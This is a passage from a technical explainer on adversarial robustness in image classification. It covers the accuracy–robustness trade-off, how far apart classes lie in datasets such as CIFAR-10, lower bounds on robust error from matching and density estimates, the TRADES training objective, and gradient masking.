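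Suppose μ = 1, the standard deviation is 2 and ε = 1.5. With four training examples, the feature's average exceeds 1.5 by luck in 31% of training sets, and the model then uses the feature in the right direction. This happens in 16% of training sets with 16 examples and in only 0.6% with 100. As the sample grows, training more often drops the feature as too weak to survive the attack, and standard performance suffers. The trade-off exists in the population, but small samples partly hide it. Raghunathan and colleagues add that perturbations this large can change the correct answer.

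When ε is well below μ, more data always help. Min and colleagues also report a middle range, just below μ, in which the loss falls, rises and falls again as examples accumulate. This seems inconsistent with the training problem as they define it, because for any ε below μ, each further example makes the average more likely to exceed ε and less likely to fall below −ε, so the loss should fall throughout. They prove separately that more data always increase the error rate itself at large radii in a two-dimensional toy problem, which they describe as highly simplified. Their experiments used support vector machines, linear regression and Gaussian mixtures, so they don't show that image networks behave this way.

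### Tasks on which every learner fails

In the three-feature example, the training method was partly responsible for the trade-off, since a better rule could have found better weights. In other tasks, the training set lacks the information needed for robust learning. Min and colleagues cite a proof by Ludwig Schmidt and others that, for some Gaussian classes, a constant number of examples is enough for ordinary learning, but the number needed for robust learning grows with the dimension.

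Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove a more extreme result. For any training-set size n, there is a family of two-class problems with three properties:

- each problem has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy
- one simple learning algorithm reaches 100% standard accuracy on all of them
- every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over the problems and training sets

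In this construction, as in the grid of Li and colleagues, a small attack erases the one easy feature. Each input has d − 1 large features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and one small feature equal to δ times the label, where δ is tiny. The label is a function φ of the large features, and φ can assign labels to their patterns in any way. A robust classifier can round the large features and apply φ, but the learner has to discover φ from examples.

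For n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the construction uses d = 23. The 22 large features then form 4,194,304 patterns, so the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. The training labels give no information about φ on any other pattern, because each pattern's label was chosen independently. Once the attacker has erased the small feature, the learner can only guess on these unseen patterns and is right half the time. Even if it answers correctly on every pattern it has seen, its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%, regardless of its computing power or network size.

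The theorem limits only robust accuracy. A trade-off with standard accuracy appears if the attacker can move the small feature by 2δ, which is enough to reverse it. On an unseen pattern, a classifier that follows the small feature is always right without an attack and always wrong under one, while a classifier that ignores it is right half the time in both cases. With enough examples to cover the patterns, the learner could determine φ, and the trade-off would disappear.

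The theorem describes an average, so a learner that happened to favour the right φ would succeed on that problem. The labels of photographs are also more regular than a random assignment, but Prach and Lampert find one part of the construction in CIFAR-10. When they projected the images onto directions that contain only a tiny share of the variation between pictures, networks could still classify them well. These directions act as non-robust features, so a robust network has to do without them and learn a harder task. Prach and Lampert also report that larger training sets reliably raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

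They also prove an upper limit on how many examples are needed. Suppose every input lies in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and some classifier is perfectly robust at ℓ∞ radius δ. Then copying the label of the nearest training example gives 99% average robust accuracy at radius δ/2 with 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ examples, where ⌈1/δ⌉ means 1/δ rounded up. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the formula gives about 10^3,700 images, so it offers no practical guidance on how many to collect. But it shows that, under these conditions, any failure to learn a robust classifier is a problem of limited data. The proof relies on inputs of different classes being at least 2δ apart, which researchers can check in image datasets.

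## How far apart the classes lie in image datasets

Yang and colleagues measured the distance between classes in four image datasets. For every training and test image, they searched for the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance in each dataset. MNIST is the standard collection of handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a part of ImageNet sorted into nine classes.

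| Dataset | Smallest distance, two training images | Smallest distance, test and training image | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

If two images of different classes are less than 2ε apart, an attacker can turn both into the image halfway between them, and any classifier will get at least one of them wrong. In all four datasets, the classes are farther apart than this. The closest two CIFAR-10 images from different classes are 0.212 apart, or 54 of the 255 colour steps, which is 3.4 times 2ε. The ratio is 18 on Restricted ImageNet but only 1.5 on SVHN.

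Yang and colleagues first removed three of the 73,257 SVHN training examples. Two were copies of the same picture, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and the third was a noisy picture with a plainly wrong label. Without these examples, the smallest distance between classes is 0.094. From Restricted ImageNet they removed three pictures that each appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy pictures.

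Duplicate images with different labels are rare elsewhere too. In *OCCAM*, Ding, Xu and Lakshmanan (2025) found none in CIFAR-10, three among 20,000 images from CIFAR-100, four among 40,000 from Tiny ImageNet and eight among 40,000 from ImageNet. The highest of these rates is 0.02%, so such duplicates can't explain a loss of several percentage points.

### A perfect classifier for separated classes

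Data are r-separated if any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. Yang and colleagues prove that such data always have a classifier with 100% standard and robust accuracy. This classifier assigns each input the class of the nearest point that can occur in the data distribution.

Suppose an attacker moves an input x of class y to x′, a distance of at most ε, with ε below r. Then

distance from x′ to class y ≤ ε

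distance from x′ to any other class ≥ 2r − ε

The first line holds because x belongs to class y. The second follows from the triangle inequality, since x is at least 2r from every other class and x′ is at most ε from x. If ε < r, then ε < 2r − ε, so y is still the closest class and the classifier is correct. CIFAR-10's measured distance gives r = 0.106, so an attack of size 0.031 leaves a cat picture within 0.031 of the cat class and at least 0.181 from every other class.

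The classifier's scores also change gradually. If each class's score is the input's distance from that class divided by r, moving the input by t changes every score by at most t/r. This makes the scores locally Lipschitz, with constant 1/r. High accuracy therefore doesn't require scores that change abruptly between nearby images.

The classifier in the proof uses every possible input of each class, not just those in a training set. A nearest-neighbour classifier applies the same rule to its training examples alone, so it can be wrong on new images. The two classifiers match only when the training set grows without limit or someone already knows where each class can occur.

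Yang and colleagues then checked whether ordinary network architectures can represent such a classifier. They trained networks with access to the test images, which would invalidate a normal test of accuracy but is acceptable for showing that a suitable network exists. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network reached 100.00% standard accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.031. The corresponding figures were 100.00% and 99.90% on SVHN, and 99.99% and 99.98% on MNIST at a radius of 0.1.

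### From a sample to the distribution

Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. Their argument has four steps:

1. The sampled images of different classes are far apart.
2. The distribution that produced them is therefore separated too.
3. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier therefore exists.
4. Better training could find it.

The theorem shows that a perfect classifier exists if the distribution is separated, but the measurements establish only that the samples are separated. A distribution can contain inputs of different classes that lie close together even when no such pair appears in a sample.

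Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, which has one strong feature and many weak ones, is a good test because the best achievable accuracies on it are known. The following calculation is original to this reference and uses the earlier values of d = 10,000 weak features, η = 0.03 and ε = 0.06.

Take one input from each class. Their values for a single weak feature differ by a normal variable with mean 0.06 and variance 2, so the difference is below 4 with a probability of about 99.53%. For the two inputs to be within 4 of each other in ℓ∞ norm, this must hold for all 10,000 features at once:

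0.9953^10,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹

A sample with about 32,000 inputs per class contains about a billion opposite-class pairs. The chance that any of them is closer than 4 is at most a billion times the chance for a single pair, or about 3 × 10⁻¹². The closest pair is typically about 4.4 apart, which is 36 times 2ε. By this measure, the artificial data look about ten times better separated than CIFAR-10.

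But no classifier for this distribution has more than 95% robust accuracy at this radius, and a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. Finding even one opposite-class pair within 2ε would take about 10^11,700 random pairs, so a large measured distance doesn't show that the distribution is separated. Two inputs are far apart in ℓ∞ norm if just one of their thousands of values differs greatly, which makes large distances almost certain when inputs have many noisy features.

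Another measurement by Yang and colleagues points to the same problem in photographs. They gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, and the smallest distance between a test image and a differently labelled training image fell from 0.220 to 0.098. Both are still well above 2ε (0.062). If CIFAR-10's labels really were random, no classifier could be expected to get more than 10% of new images right, but the dataset would still pass the separation test. MNIST also passes with random labels at a radius of 0.1, while SVHN and Restricted ImageNet fail.

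Yang and colleagues ran this test to show that real classes are further apart than randomly labelled ones, and the closest pairs of images with different labels support that. But the average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label is almost the same with true labels (0.479) as with random labels (0.476). Most images evidently have no close neighbour of any class, so the training set contains very little information about what lies within 0.031 or 0.062 of a typical image.

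### The authors' caveat and a better argument

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem applies to whole distributions, but they measured only samples, so the measurements don't imply that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on the distribution. They point out that test images are also far from training images of other classes. If the classes do come close somewhere, such cases must be too rare to appear in the test sets, so Yang and colleagues still expect high accuracy and robustness on those sets.

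This reply doesn't solve the sampling problem. In the artificial data, test inputs would also be at least about 4 away from every training input of the other class. Some classifier would be perfect on that test set, just as Yang and colleagues' networks are nearly perfect on theirs, but finding it requires seeing the test set. A classifier chosen without the test inputs would still be subject to the limits that Tsipras and colleagues proved.

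Yang and colleagues also reply directly to Tsipras and colleagues, pointing out that the artificial distribution is not r-separated, because its strong feature is sometimes wrong and normal distributions extend without limit. That is correct, but measuring a sample would not reveal it. They add that the theorem requires ε to be at least 2η, whereas the usual ε for images is far below the measured r. This compares different quantities, since η is the average value of one weak feature and r is half the smallest distance between whole images. In the artificial sample, the measured r is about 2.2, which is also far above the ε of 0.06.

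A better argument for separation relies on what the labels mean rather than on measured distances. Suppose that every photograph has one correct label and that no change of size up to ε alters it, as Pang and colleagues assume for 8/255. If a cat picture and a dog picture were within 2ε of each other, the image halfway between them would be within ε of both, so it would have to be both a cat and a dog, which contradicts the assumption. The classes must therefore be more than 2ε apart, and a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of this size exists.

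Some photographs are ambiguous, and Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, use this to argue against the claim that image classes are well separated. Taking and compressing a photograph loses information, so a picture that looks like a cat may show a dog from behind. They note that annotators disagreed about more than a third of CIFAR-10 images in CIFAR-10H, a collection of additional human labels. One dissenting annotator is enough to count an image in that third, so the share that is seriously ambiguous may be much smaller.

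The theorem is still useful when a few images are ambiguous. If removing a share s of the images leaves the rest separated, the theorem provides a classifier that is right on the rest, with or without an attack, so its standard and robust accuracy are both at least 1 − s. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, removing the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is wrong leaves the classes 2 apart, which gives the familiar classifier with 95% on both measures. For photographs, the unavoidable loss is at most the share of images that are ambiguous or too close to another class. If that share is 2%, robustness need not lower standard accuracy by more than two points.

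### Whether training could find the classifier

Training may fail to find a perfect classifier even when the network can represent one. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports a case of this. Each unit in its networks stores a list of numbers and outputs the ℓ∞ distance between its input and that list, plus a constant. Changing each pixel by at most ε therefore changes each of the network's scores by at most ε. If the correct class leads by more than 2ε, that lead certifies that no such change can alter the prediction.

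They prove that, for any r-separated set of n training examples, a two-layer network of this kind with n hidden units has 100% certified accuracy on those examples. Each hidden unit stores one example, and the second layer finds the smallest distance for each class. A network for CIFAR-10 would need 50,000 hidden units, which is feasible. On new images, though, this network is just a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the theorem does not guarantee its accuracy there.

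Training did much worse than this construction, even on the training set. The existing method rewarded a lead of up to 80/255 over the other classes, but only 1.62% of CIFAR-10 training images reached 80/255. After 4,000 passes through the data, the share was still below 2.5%. In the constructed network, the average lead would be 0.479, or about 122/255.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced the failure to the smoother norm that replaced the ℓ∞ norm during training. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest value, so most weights get no gradient from it. Training therefore started with the smoother norm and moved gradually towards ℓ∞. With the smoother norm, a six-layer network could amplify a change in the image several hundred times, so a large lead no longer guaranteed robustness. A new loss function that accounted for this amplification raised certified accuracy on test images at 8/255 from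 33.30% to 40.06%.

The architecture was the same before and after, so training had caused part of the shortfall. The rest may have other causes. Prach and Lampert construct cases where a perfect classifier exists but the training data contain too little information to find it.

Certification methods can also fail on separated data. One such method, interval bound propagation, tracks the range of values each unit can take under attack. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite a proof by Mirman and others that, for a certain separated dataset of three points, this method can't certify perfect robustness for any conventional network. A low certified accuracy may therefore be due to the certification method as well as the classifier.

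### Limits computed by pairing images

Other researchers have calculated the best robust accuracy that any classifier could have on a given set of images. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, did this for two equally common classes. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. In their version, moving an image of one class onto an image of the other costs nothing if an attacker can make the two identical, and costs 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest possible average cost, then

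lowest possible robust error = (1 − C)/2

With a finite set of images, this becomes a matching problem. Suppose each of two classes has k images, and two images from different classes are connected if they are at most 2ε apart. The problem is to choose as many connected pairs as possible without using any image twice. A classifier makes at least one mistake in each pair, so if there are m pairs, its robust error is at least m/(2k). With 2,000 images per class and 200 pairs, for example, the error is at least 5%.

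This limit is exact. By a theorem of König and Egerváry, some set of m images includes at least one from every connected pair. A classifier can be right on all the other images, because no two of them conflict. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, also computes the best attack by matching and derives limits that depend on the geometry of the classes rather than on a particular classifier.

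Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), using 2,000 training images per class. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the classes were so far apart that the calculated limits were of little interest. They therefore used ℓ2 attacks in their main experiments and compared the calculated limit with the error of adversarially trained networks under PGD.

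The trained networks had higher errors than the theoretical minimum, and the gap widened with the radius, most of all on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training stopped converging beyond an ℓ2 radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet the radius at which no classifier could do better than guessing was much larger for CIFAR-10 than for the other two datasets, so difficulty in training is a poor guide to how close the images of different classes are.

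For ℓ∞ attacks, the distances that Yang and colleagues measured show when such a limit first exceeds zero. No mistake is forced until ε reaches half the smallest distance between classes. On the training sets, after the removals, that happens at these radii:

- 0.369 on MNIST
- 0.106 on CIFAR-10, or 27/255
- 0.047 on SVHN, or 12/255
- 0.090 on Restricted ImageNet, or 23/255

The effect is tiny at first, since one close pair among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images forces an error of 0.002%. At the usual radius of 8/255, the limit allows 100% robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Yang and colleagues report that Bhagoji and colleagues, and separately Muni Sreenivas Pydi and Varun Jog, found the unavoidable error to be zero at typical radii, and take this as further evidence that these benchmarks don't demonstrate a trade-off.

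With more than two classes, pairing images no longer gives the exact limit. Suppose a cat, a dog and a horse picture are all within 2ε of one another. A classifier can be robustly right on only one, so it makes two mistakes. The matching can include only one pair, so it counts only one mistake. A 2023 paper by Sihui Dai and others addresses the many-class problem, and *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) cites several other approaches. None of these methods can show that any error is unavoidable on the CIFAR-10 training images at 8/255, because no two images of different classes are close enough to conflict.

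These limits have the same weakness as the separation measurements, and the formula of Bhagoji and colleagues for normal distributions shows how serious it can be. For two equally common classes with means +μ and −μ and independent noise of variance 1, they prove that the best robust error against an ℓ∞ attack is Φ(−α). Here α is the length of the mean after the attacker has reduced each of its components by up to ε. With only the 10,000 weak features of the earlier example, each mean component is 0.03, and the exact limits are:

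| ε | α | Lowest possible robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.13% |
| 0.015 | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| 0.03 | 0 | 50% |

At a radius of 0.03, the attacker can erase the difference between the classes completely, which reduces every classifier to guessing. But among 2,000 sampled inputs per class, the closest opposite-class pair is typically about 4.5 apart. Matching would therefore estimate the unavoidable error as zero until ε reached about 2.2, roughly 75 times that radius.

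On average, the lowest possible error on a sample is no higher than on the full distribution, because the best classifier for the sample can fit patterns that occur there by chance. A positive result from matching is therefore evidence that the full distribution is difficult too, but a result of zero does not rule out any level of difficulty.

### Limits computed from estimated densities

Zhang and Sun's result is much more pessimistic. They calculate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of only 2/255, a quarter of the usual size. The best published certified accuracy they cite rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. If the limit is right, certified training can't improve much further.

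They start with the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve on unaltered inputs. They estimate each class's density with kernel density estimation, which replaces every sampled image with a small cloud of probability and adds the clouds together. They then spread the densities further by averaging them over all changes of size up to ε, and calculate which inputs a classifier could still label robustly.

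They prove that this averaging can never reduce the Bayes error. It moves inputs from many points to the same place, where a classifier must give them all one label instead of choosing the best label for each original point. On Moons, an artificial dataset of two crescents, averaging over a radius of 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%.

The estimates of Zhang and Sun and those from matching differ mainly in what they assume about the space between images. Matching treats the sampled images as the only ones that exist. CIFAR-10 images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, so an attack of 2/255 (0.008) produces no conflicts. Kernel density estimation spreads each image into a cloud of probability over nearby points, and the result depends on how wide the clouds are. Very narrow clouds would barely overlap and would give nearly the same answer as matching, while wide ones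 make the classes overlap even where no real photograph is ambiguous. With 3,072 pixel values per image and a few thousand images per class, the data provide little basis for choosing the width.

Ambiguous labels account for only a small part of the estimated loss. Zhang and Sun estimate a Bayes error of 3.1% to 5.2% on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, but an unavoidable robust error of 25.0% to 32.7%. They also prove that, with ten classes, the robust error is at least 10/9 of the Bayes error, which gives a lower bound of only 3.4% to 5.8% here. The rest of the estimated robust error arises because the estimated densities place many images close to the boundaries between classes.

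Even that smaller bound uses a strict definition of robustness, under which an input fails if its label is at all uncertain. If 99 people out of 100 call a picture a cat, answering "cat" normally counts as right 99% of the time, but under this definition the picture counts as a complete failure. When Zhang and Sun extended this requirement to neighbouring inputs, their certified network's score on Moons fell from 84.24% to almost zero. They suggest such drops may be a reason to rethink the requirement. The 67.49% limit uses the more common definition, which compares predictions with the original label.

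Another problem is that the formula behind that limit counts the perturbation twice. It starts with inputs already moved by a random allowed change, then counts all those within ε of the decision boundary as errors. In the ordinary definition, an attacker moves each original input only once.

Another calculation made for this reference shows the effect in the earlier example of two separated groups. Negative points lie evenly between 0 and 0.4 and positive ones between 0.6 and 1. With ε = 0.09, a cut at 0.5 has 100% robust accuracy. In Zhang and Sun's formula, the random change first spreads the positive points down to 0.51, and any below 0.58 count as errors. That is 3.4% of the points, so the formula gives a limit on robust accuracy of 96.6%, which the cut at 0.5 exceeds. For two equally common normal classes with means +1 and −1, variance 1 and ε = 0.5, the formula gives a limit of 68.4%,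 but a cut at zero has 69.1% robust accuracy.

Experiments also cast doubt on the CIFAR-10 figure. Zhang and Sun define their limit over every possible classifier, so it should also apply to networks without certificates. At the same radius of 2/255, the robust self-training network of Raghunathan and colleagues kept 83.50% accuracy under PGD attack, 16 percentage points above the supposed limit. PGD can overestimate robust accuracy, but the two figures would agree only if it had missed errors on about one in six test images.

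The limit may be less severe for *probabilistic* robustness, which requires a classifier to be right on most allowed changes to an input instead of all of them. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) derives the best decision rule for this goal. That rule's error is at least the Bayes error for ordinary robustness within a much smaller radius than the one in which the changes occur.

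## TRADES and the split of robust error into two parts

Nobody knows whether a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for photographs, so engineers have to choose among imperfect ones. Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES for this choice. It splits robust error into two parts and lets the trainer decide how much weight each gets.

### Standard error plus boundary error

Suppose a binary classifier gives each input x a score f(x) and predicts the label +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. If the true label is y, the prediction is correct when f(x) · y is positive. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary.

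An input adds to the robust error if at least one allowed change makes the answer wrong. Making no change is allowed, so this group includes every input that the classifier gets wrong unaltered. The rest of the group are inputs that it gets right but that an attacker can push to the boundary or across it. No input is of both kinds, so the two shares add up:

robust error = standard error + boundary error

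The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. It equals standard accuracy minus robust accuracy.

Ten points on a line show how the count works. The negative points lie at −2.7, −2, −1.2, −0.3 and 0.2, and the positive ones at −0.6, 0.4, 1.5, 2.2 and 3. The classifier labels points to the right of a cut as positive, and an attacker can move any point by up to 0.5.

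| Cut | Wrong unaltered | Right, but within 0.5 of the cut | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 and 0.2 | −0.3 and 0.4 | 40% |
| 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 30% |
| 0.95 | −0.6 and 0.4 | none | 20% |

With the cut at 0, the point at 0.2 is both misclassified and close to the cut, but it counts only once, as a standard error. Prediction-change error would count all three points near the cut.

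Moving the cut from 0.3 to 0.95 removes both boundary errors and adds one standard error. Classifiers with more cuts can't avoid this trade-off. The points at −0.6 and −0.3 have different labels and are less than 2ε apart, as are the points at 0.2 and 0.4, so every classifier makes at least one robust error in each pair. Any classifier with only two robust errors misclassifies two of the unaltered points. A classifier with several cuts can classify all ten unaltered points correctly, but then at least four of them are boundary errors.

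The trade-off comes from where the points lie, and the identity only measures it. If the points at −0.6 and 0.4 were negative, both parts of the robust error would be zero for the cut at 0.95. Both parts can also be zero on any r-separated data when ε is below r.

Even an unavoidable boundary error doesn't imply a trade-off. In the earlier example of two equally common normal classes, the best classifier had a boundary error of 15 points, but the same cut minimized both standard and robust error. Zhang and colleagues prove that for some distributions, some inputs must lie near the boundary. They assume that an input's coordinates are independent and all follow the same density, from a family that includes the normal distribution. For any classifier that answers "positive" half the time, the share of inputs within ε of the boundary is at least proportional to ε when ε is small. For a normal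 distribution, a flat boundary through the middle gives the lowest possible share.

### An upper bound that training can reduce

Training can't minimise either kind of error directly. Each input contributes either 0 or 1, so a tiny change to the network's parameters usually leaves the count unchanged, and the gradient is zero. Even when ε is zero, finding the classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it efficiently. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss φ(α), where α is the score times the label. One example is the hinge loss, φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0).

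A surrogate helps only if choosing the wrong label makes it larger. Suppose an input is positive with probability 0.8. A score of α then has an average hinge loss of

0.8 · max(1 − α, 0) + 0.2 · max(1 + α, 0)

The lowest possible average loss is 0.4, at a score of 1. Among scores of zero or below, which do not favour the more likely label, the lowest average loss is 1. A loss is classification-calibrated if scores that do not favour the more likely label always have a strictly higher average loss than the best score, except when both labels are equally likely. The hinge, logistic, exponential and sigmoid losses all meet this condition.

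In the example, the wrong label adds 0.6 to the loss, which equals the accuracy lost, since "negative" is right 20% of the time and "positive" 80%. For other losses, the relation is less direct. Zhang and colleagues use a result by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, in which "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value:

ψ(excess standard error) ≤ excess surrogate loss

The function ψ depends on the loss. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so an excess loss of 0.2 guarantees an excess error of at most 20 percentage points. For the exponential loss, exp(−α), ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), so the same excess loss guarantees only that the excess error is at most 60 percentage points.

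If R* is the standard error of the Bayes-optimal classifier, the upper bound of Zhang and colleagues is

robust error − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹(excess surrogate loss) + E[ max over x′ of φ( f(x) · f(x′) / λ ) ]

where x′ ranges over all inputs within ε of x. The bound holds for any classifier, any distribution and any positive λ. The identity splits the left side into the excess standard error and the boundary error, and the inequality above limits the first of these.

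The proof bounds the boundary error by the share of inputs whose answer an attacker can change, whether or not that answer was right. When the answer changes, f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, so their product is negative, and dividing it by λ doesn't change the sign. Each of the four losses is at least 1 for negative values, so the average of φ is at least the share of such inputs.

This reasoning counts some inputs twice. In the ten-point example with the cut at 0, the second term includes the point at 0.2, which the first term already counts. The second term can also be positive for inputs that no attacker can affect.

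Zhang and colleagues tested the bound by training networks to tell ones from threes in MNIST, with the hinge loss and ε = 0.1. The two sides of the inequality differed by 0.006 to 0.007, which they take as evidence that the bound is tight. But the robust error on the left side was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the error it limits.

### What the lower bound claims

Zhang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, but only for specially chosen distributions. If φ approaches zero as its argument grows, as all four losses do, then for any θ between 0 and 1 there is a distribution, a classifier and a λ for which the left side of the upper bound equals θ and the right side is almost equal to it.

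The proof needs only two possible inputs. With the hinge loss and θ = 0.6, each can have a 0.8 probability of being positive. The classifier always predicts "negative", so it is wrong 80% of the time, compared with 20% for the Bayes-optimal classifier. Its boundary error is zero because no attack can change its prediction. A small enough λ also brings the second term of the bound close to zero.

The result rules out a smaller bound of the same form that holds for every distribution and classifier. It doesn't show that the bound is tight for photographs or for classifiers with boundary errors, because the classifier in the proof has none.

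Calibration in this theorem concerns standard error, and it is much harder to achieve for robust error. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) proves that no convex surrogate is calibrated for robust error when the classifier must be linear. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022), by Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, shows that no convex surrogate can be calibrated or consistent for robust error. A loss is consistent if driving it to its minimum also drives the error to its minimum. For standard error, calibrated convex losses of this kind are consistent when training can choose any classifier, but *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) finds that calibration does not generally imply consistency for robust error. A low value of Zhang and colleagues' bound guarantees a low robust error, but their theorem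 does not show that the classifier with the lowest bound is the most robust.

### How TRADES trains a network

For training, Zhang and colleagues drop ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and rely on λ to make up for it. With more than two classes, f(x) is a list of probabilities, and a loss L that compares two such lists replaces φ:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here θ again stands for the network's parameters. The first term is small when the network labels unaltered images correctly, and the second is small when its predictions stay the same under attack. The weight 1/λ is the β that Pang and colleagues varied in their TRADES experiments.

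Zhang and colleagues describe L as cross-entropy, while *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) writes the second term as a KL divergence. The search for x′ is the same either way, because the two quantities differ only by an amount that depends on f(x), not on x′.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of 128 images with their labels.
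2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each image to get a starting point for x′. Without the noise, x′ would equal x, where the difference between the predictions is at its minimum. The gradient there is zero, so the search would have no direction to follow.
3. From there, run ten steps of PGD to increase the difference between f(x) and f(x′), with a step size of 0.007 and a radius of 0.031.
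4. Calculate both terms of the loss with the resulting x′ and adjust the network's parameters to reduce their sum.

The theorem doesn't fully cover this procedure, because it applies to two classes and an exact maximum over x′. Zhang and colleagues call the algorithm a heuristic. Having many classes can also distort the second term. *THAT* (2021) points out that KL divergence sums contributions from every class, so classes with tiny probabilities can together dominate the total.

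Plain adversarial training compares the prediction on the attacked image with the label and does not use the prediction on the unaltered image. TRADES compares the prediction on the unaltered image with the label, and the predictions on the two images with each other. The table gives the loss for two networks when there are two classes and the correct label is "cat", using cross-entropy for comparisons with the label and KL divergence for comparisons between predictions.

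| "Cat" probability, unaltered | "Cat" probability, attacked | Plain adversarial loss | TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | TRADES, 1/λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.51 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Both networks have the same plain adversarial loss. With a weight of 1, the TRADES loss is lower for the network that is more confident on the unaltered image. With a weight of 6, it is lower for the one whose prediction doesn't change, even though that network is less confident in the right answer.

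The second term doesn't use the label, so a wrong prediction adds nothing to it if the prediction stays the same when the image is perturbed. Researchers can therefore also compute this term on unlabelled images.

### Changing the weight

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with ten values of 1/λ. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, and a small convolutional network on MNIST with ε = 0.1. They measured robust accuracy under PGD, with 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. The table shows seven of the ten values. The boundary error is the difference between the two CIFAR-10 accuracies.

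| 1/λ | CIFAR-10 standard | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-10 boundary error | MNIST standard | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 51.85% | 99.38% | 92.18% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
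| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

Raising the weight from its lowest value to its highest cut the boundary error on CIFAR-10 by 33.7 points and increased the standard error by 9.6, so robust accuracy rose by 24.1. Most of the gain came at low weights. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 added 11.2 points of robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy by 1.8, while going from 3 to 5 added only 1.0 point and lowered standard accuracy by 2.1.

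On MNIST, standard accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the whole range, while robust accuracy rose by 4.6 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because MNIST is an easier task.

If training found a network with both terms close to zero on new images, the weight would hardly matter. It matters a great deal on CIFAR-10, so this training procedure did not find such a network. The results don't show whether one exists, whether 50,000 images are enough to learn it, or whether another method would find it.

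### When PGD overstates robustness

The robust accuracies at low weights may be overestimates. Li, Liang and colleagues found that some TRADES runs produce gradient masking, in which the gradients no longer lead the attack to harmful changes that do exist. The second term of the loss is then small only because the attack fails to find these changes. In some training epochs, their network classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones.

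They called a run unstable if accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Using ResNet-18 and batches of 256, they found these numbers of unstable runs:

| 1/λ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 0 of 6 | 7 of 10 |
| 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 |

Smaller batches and higher learning rates made masking more common on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 128 and weights as low as 0.1, a combination that Li, Liang and colleagues did not test on CIFAR-10. If masking occurred in Zhang and colleagues' runs, the true robust accuracy at low weights is lower than the table shows, and raising the weight improved robustness by more than the table shows.

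Masking can also make the trade-off seem to disappear. On CIFAR-100, Li, Liang and colleagues trained two networks with identical settings (1/λ = 3) but different random seeds:

| Run | Standard | PGD | AutoAttack |
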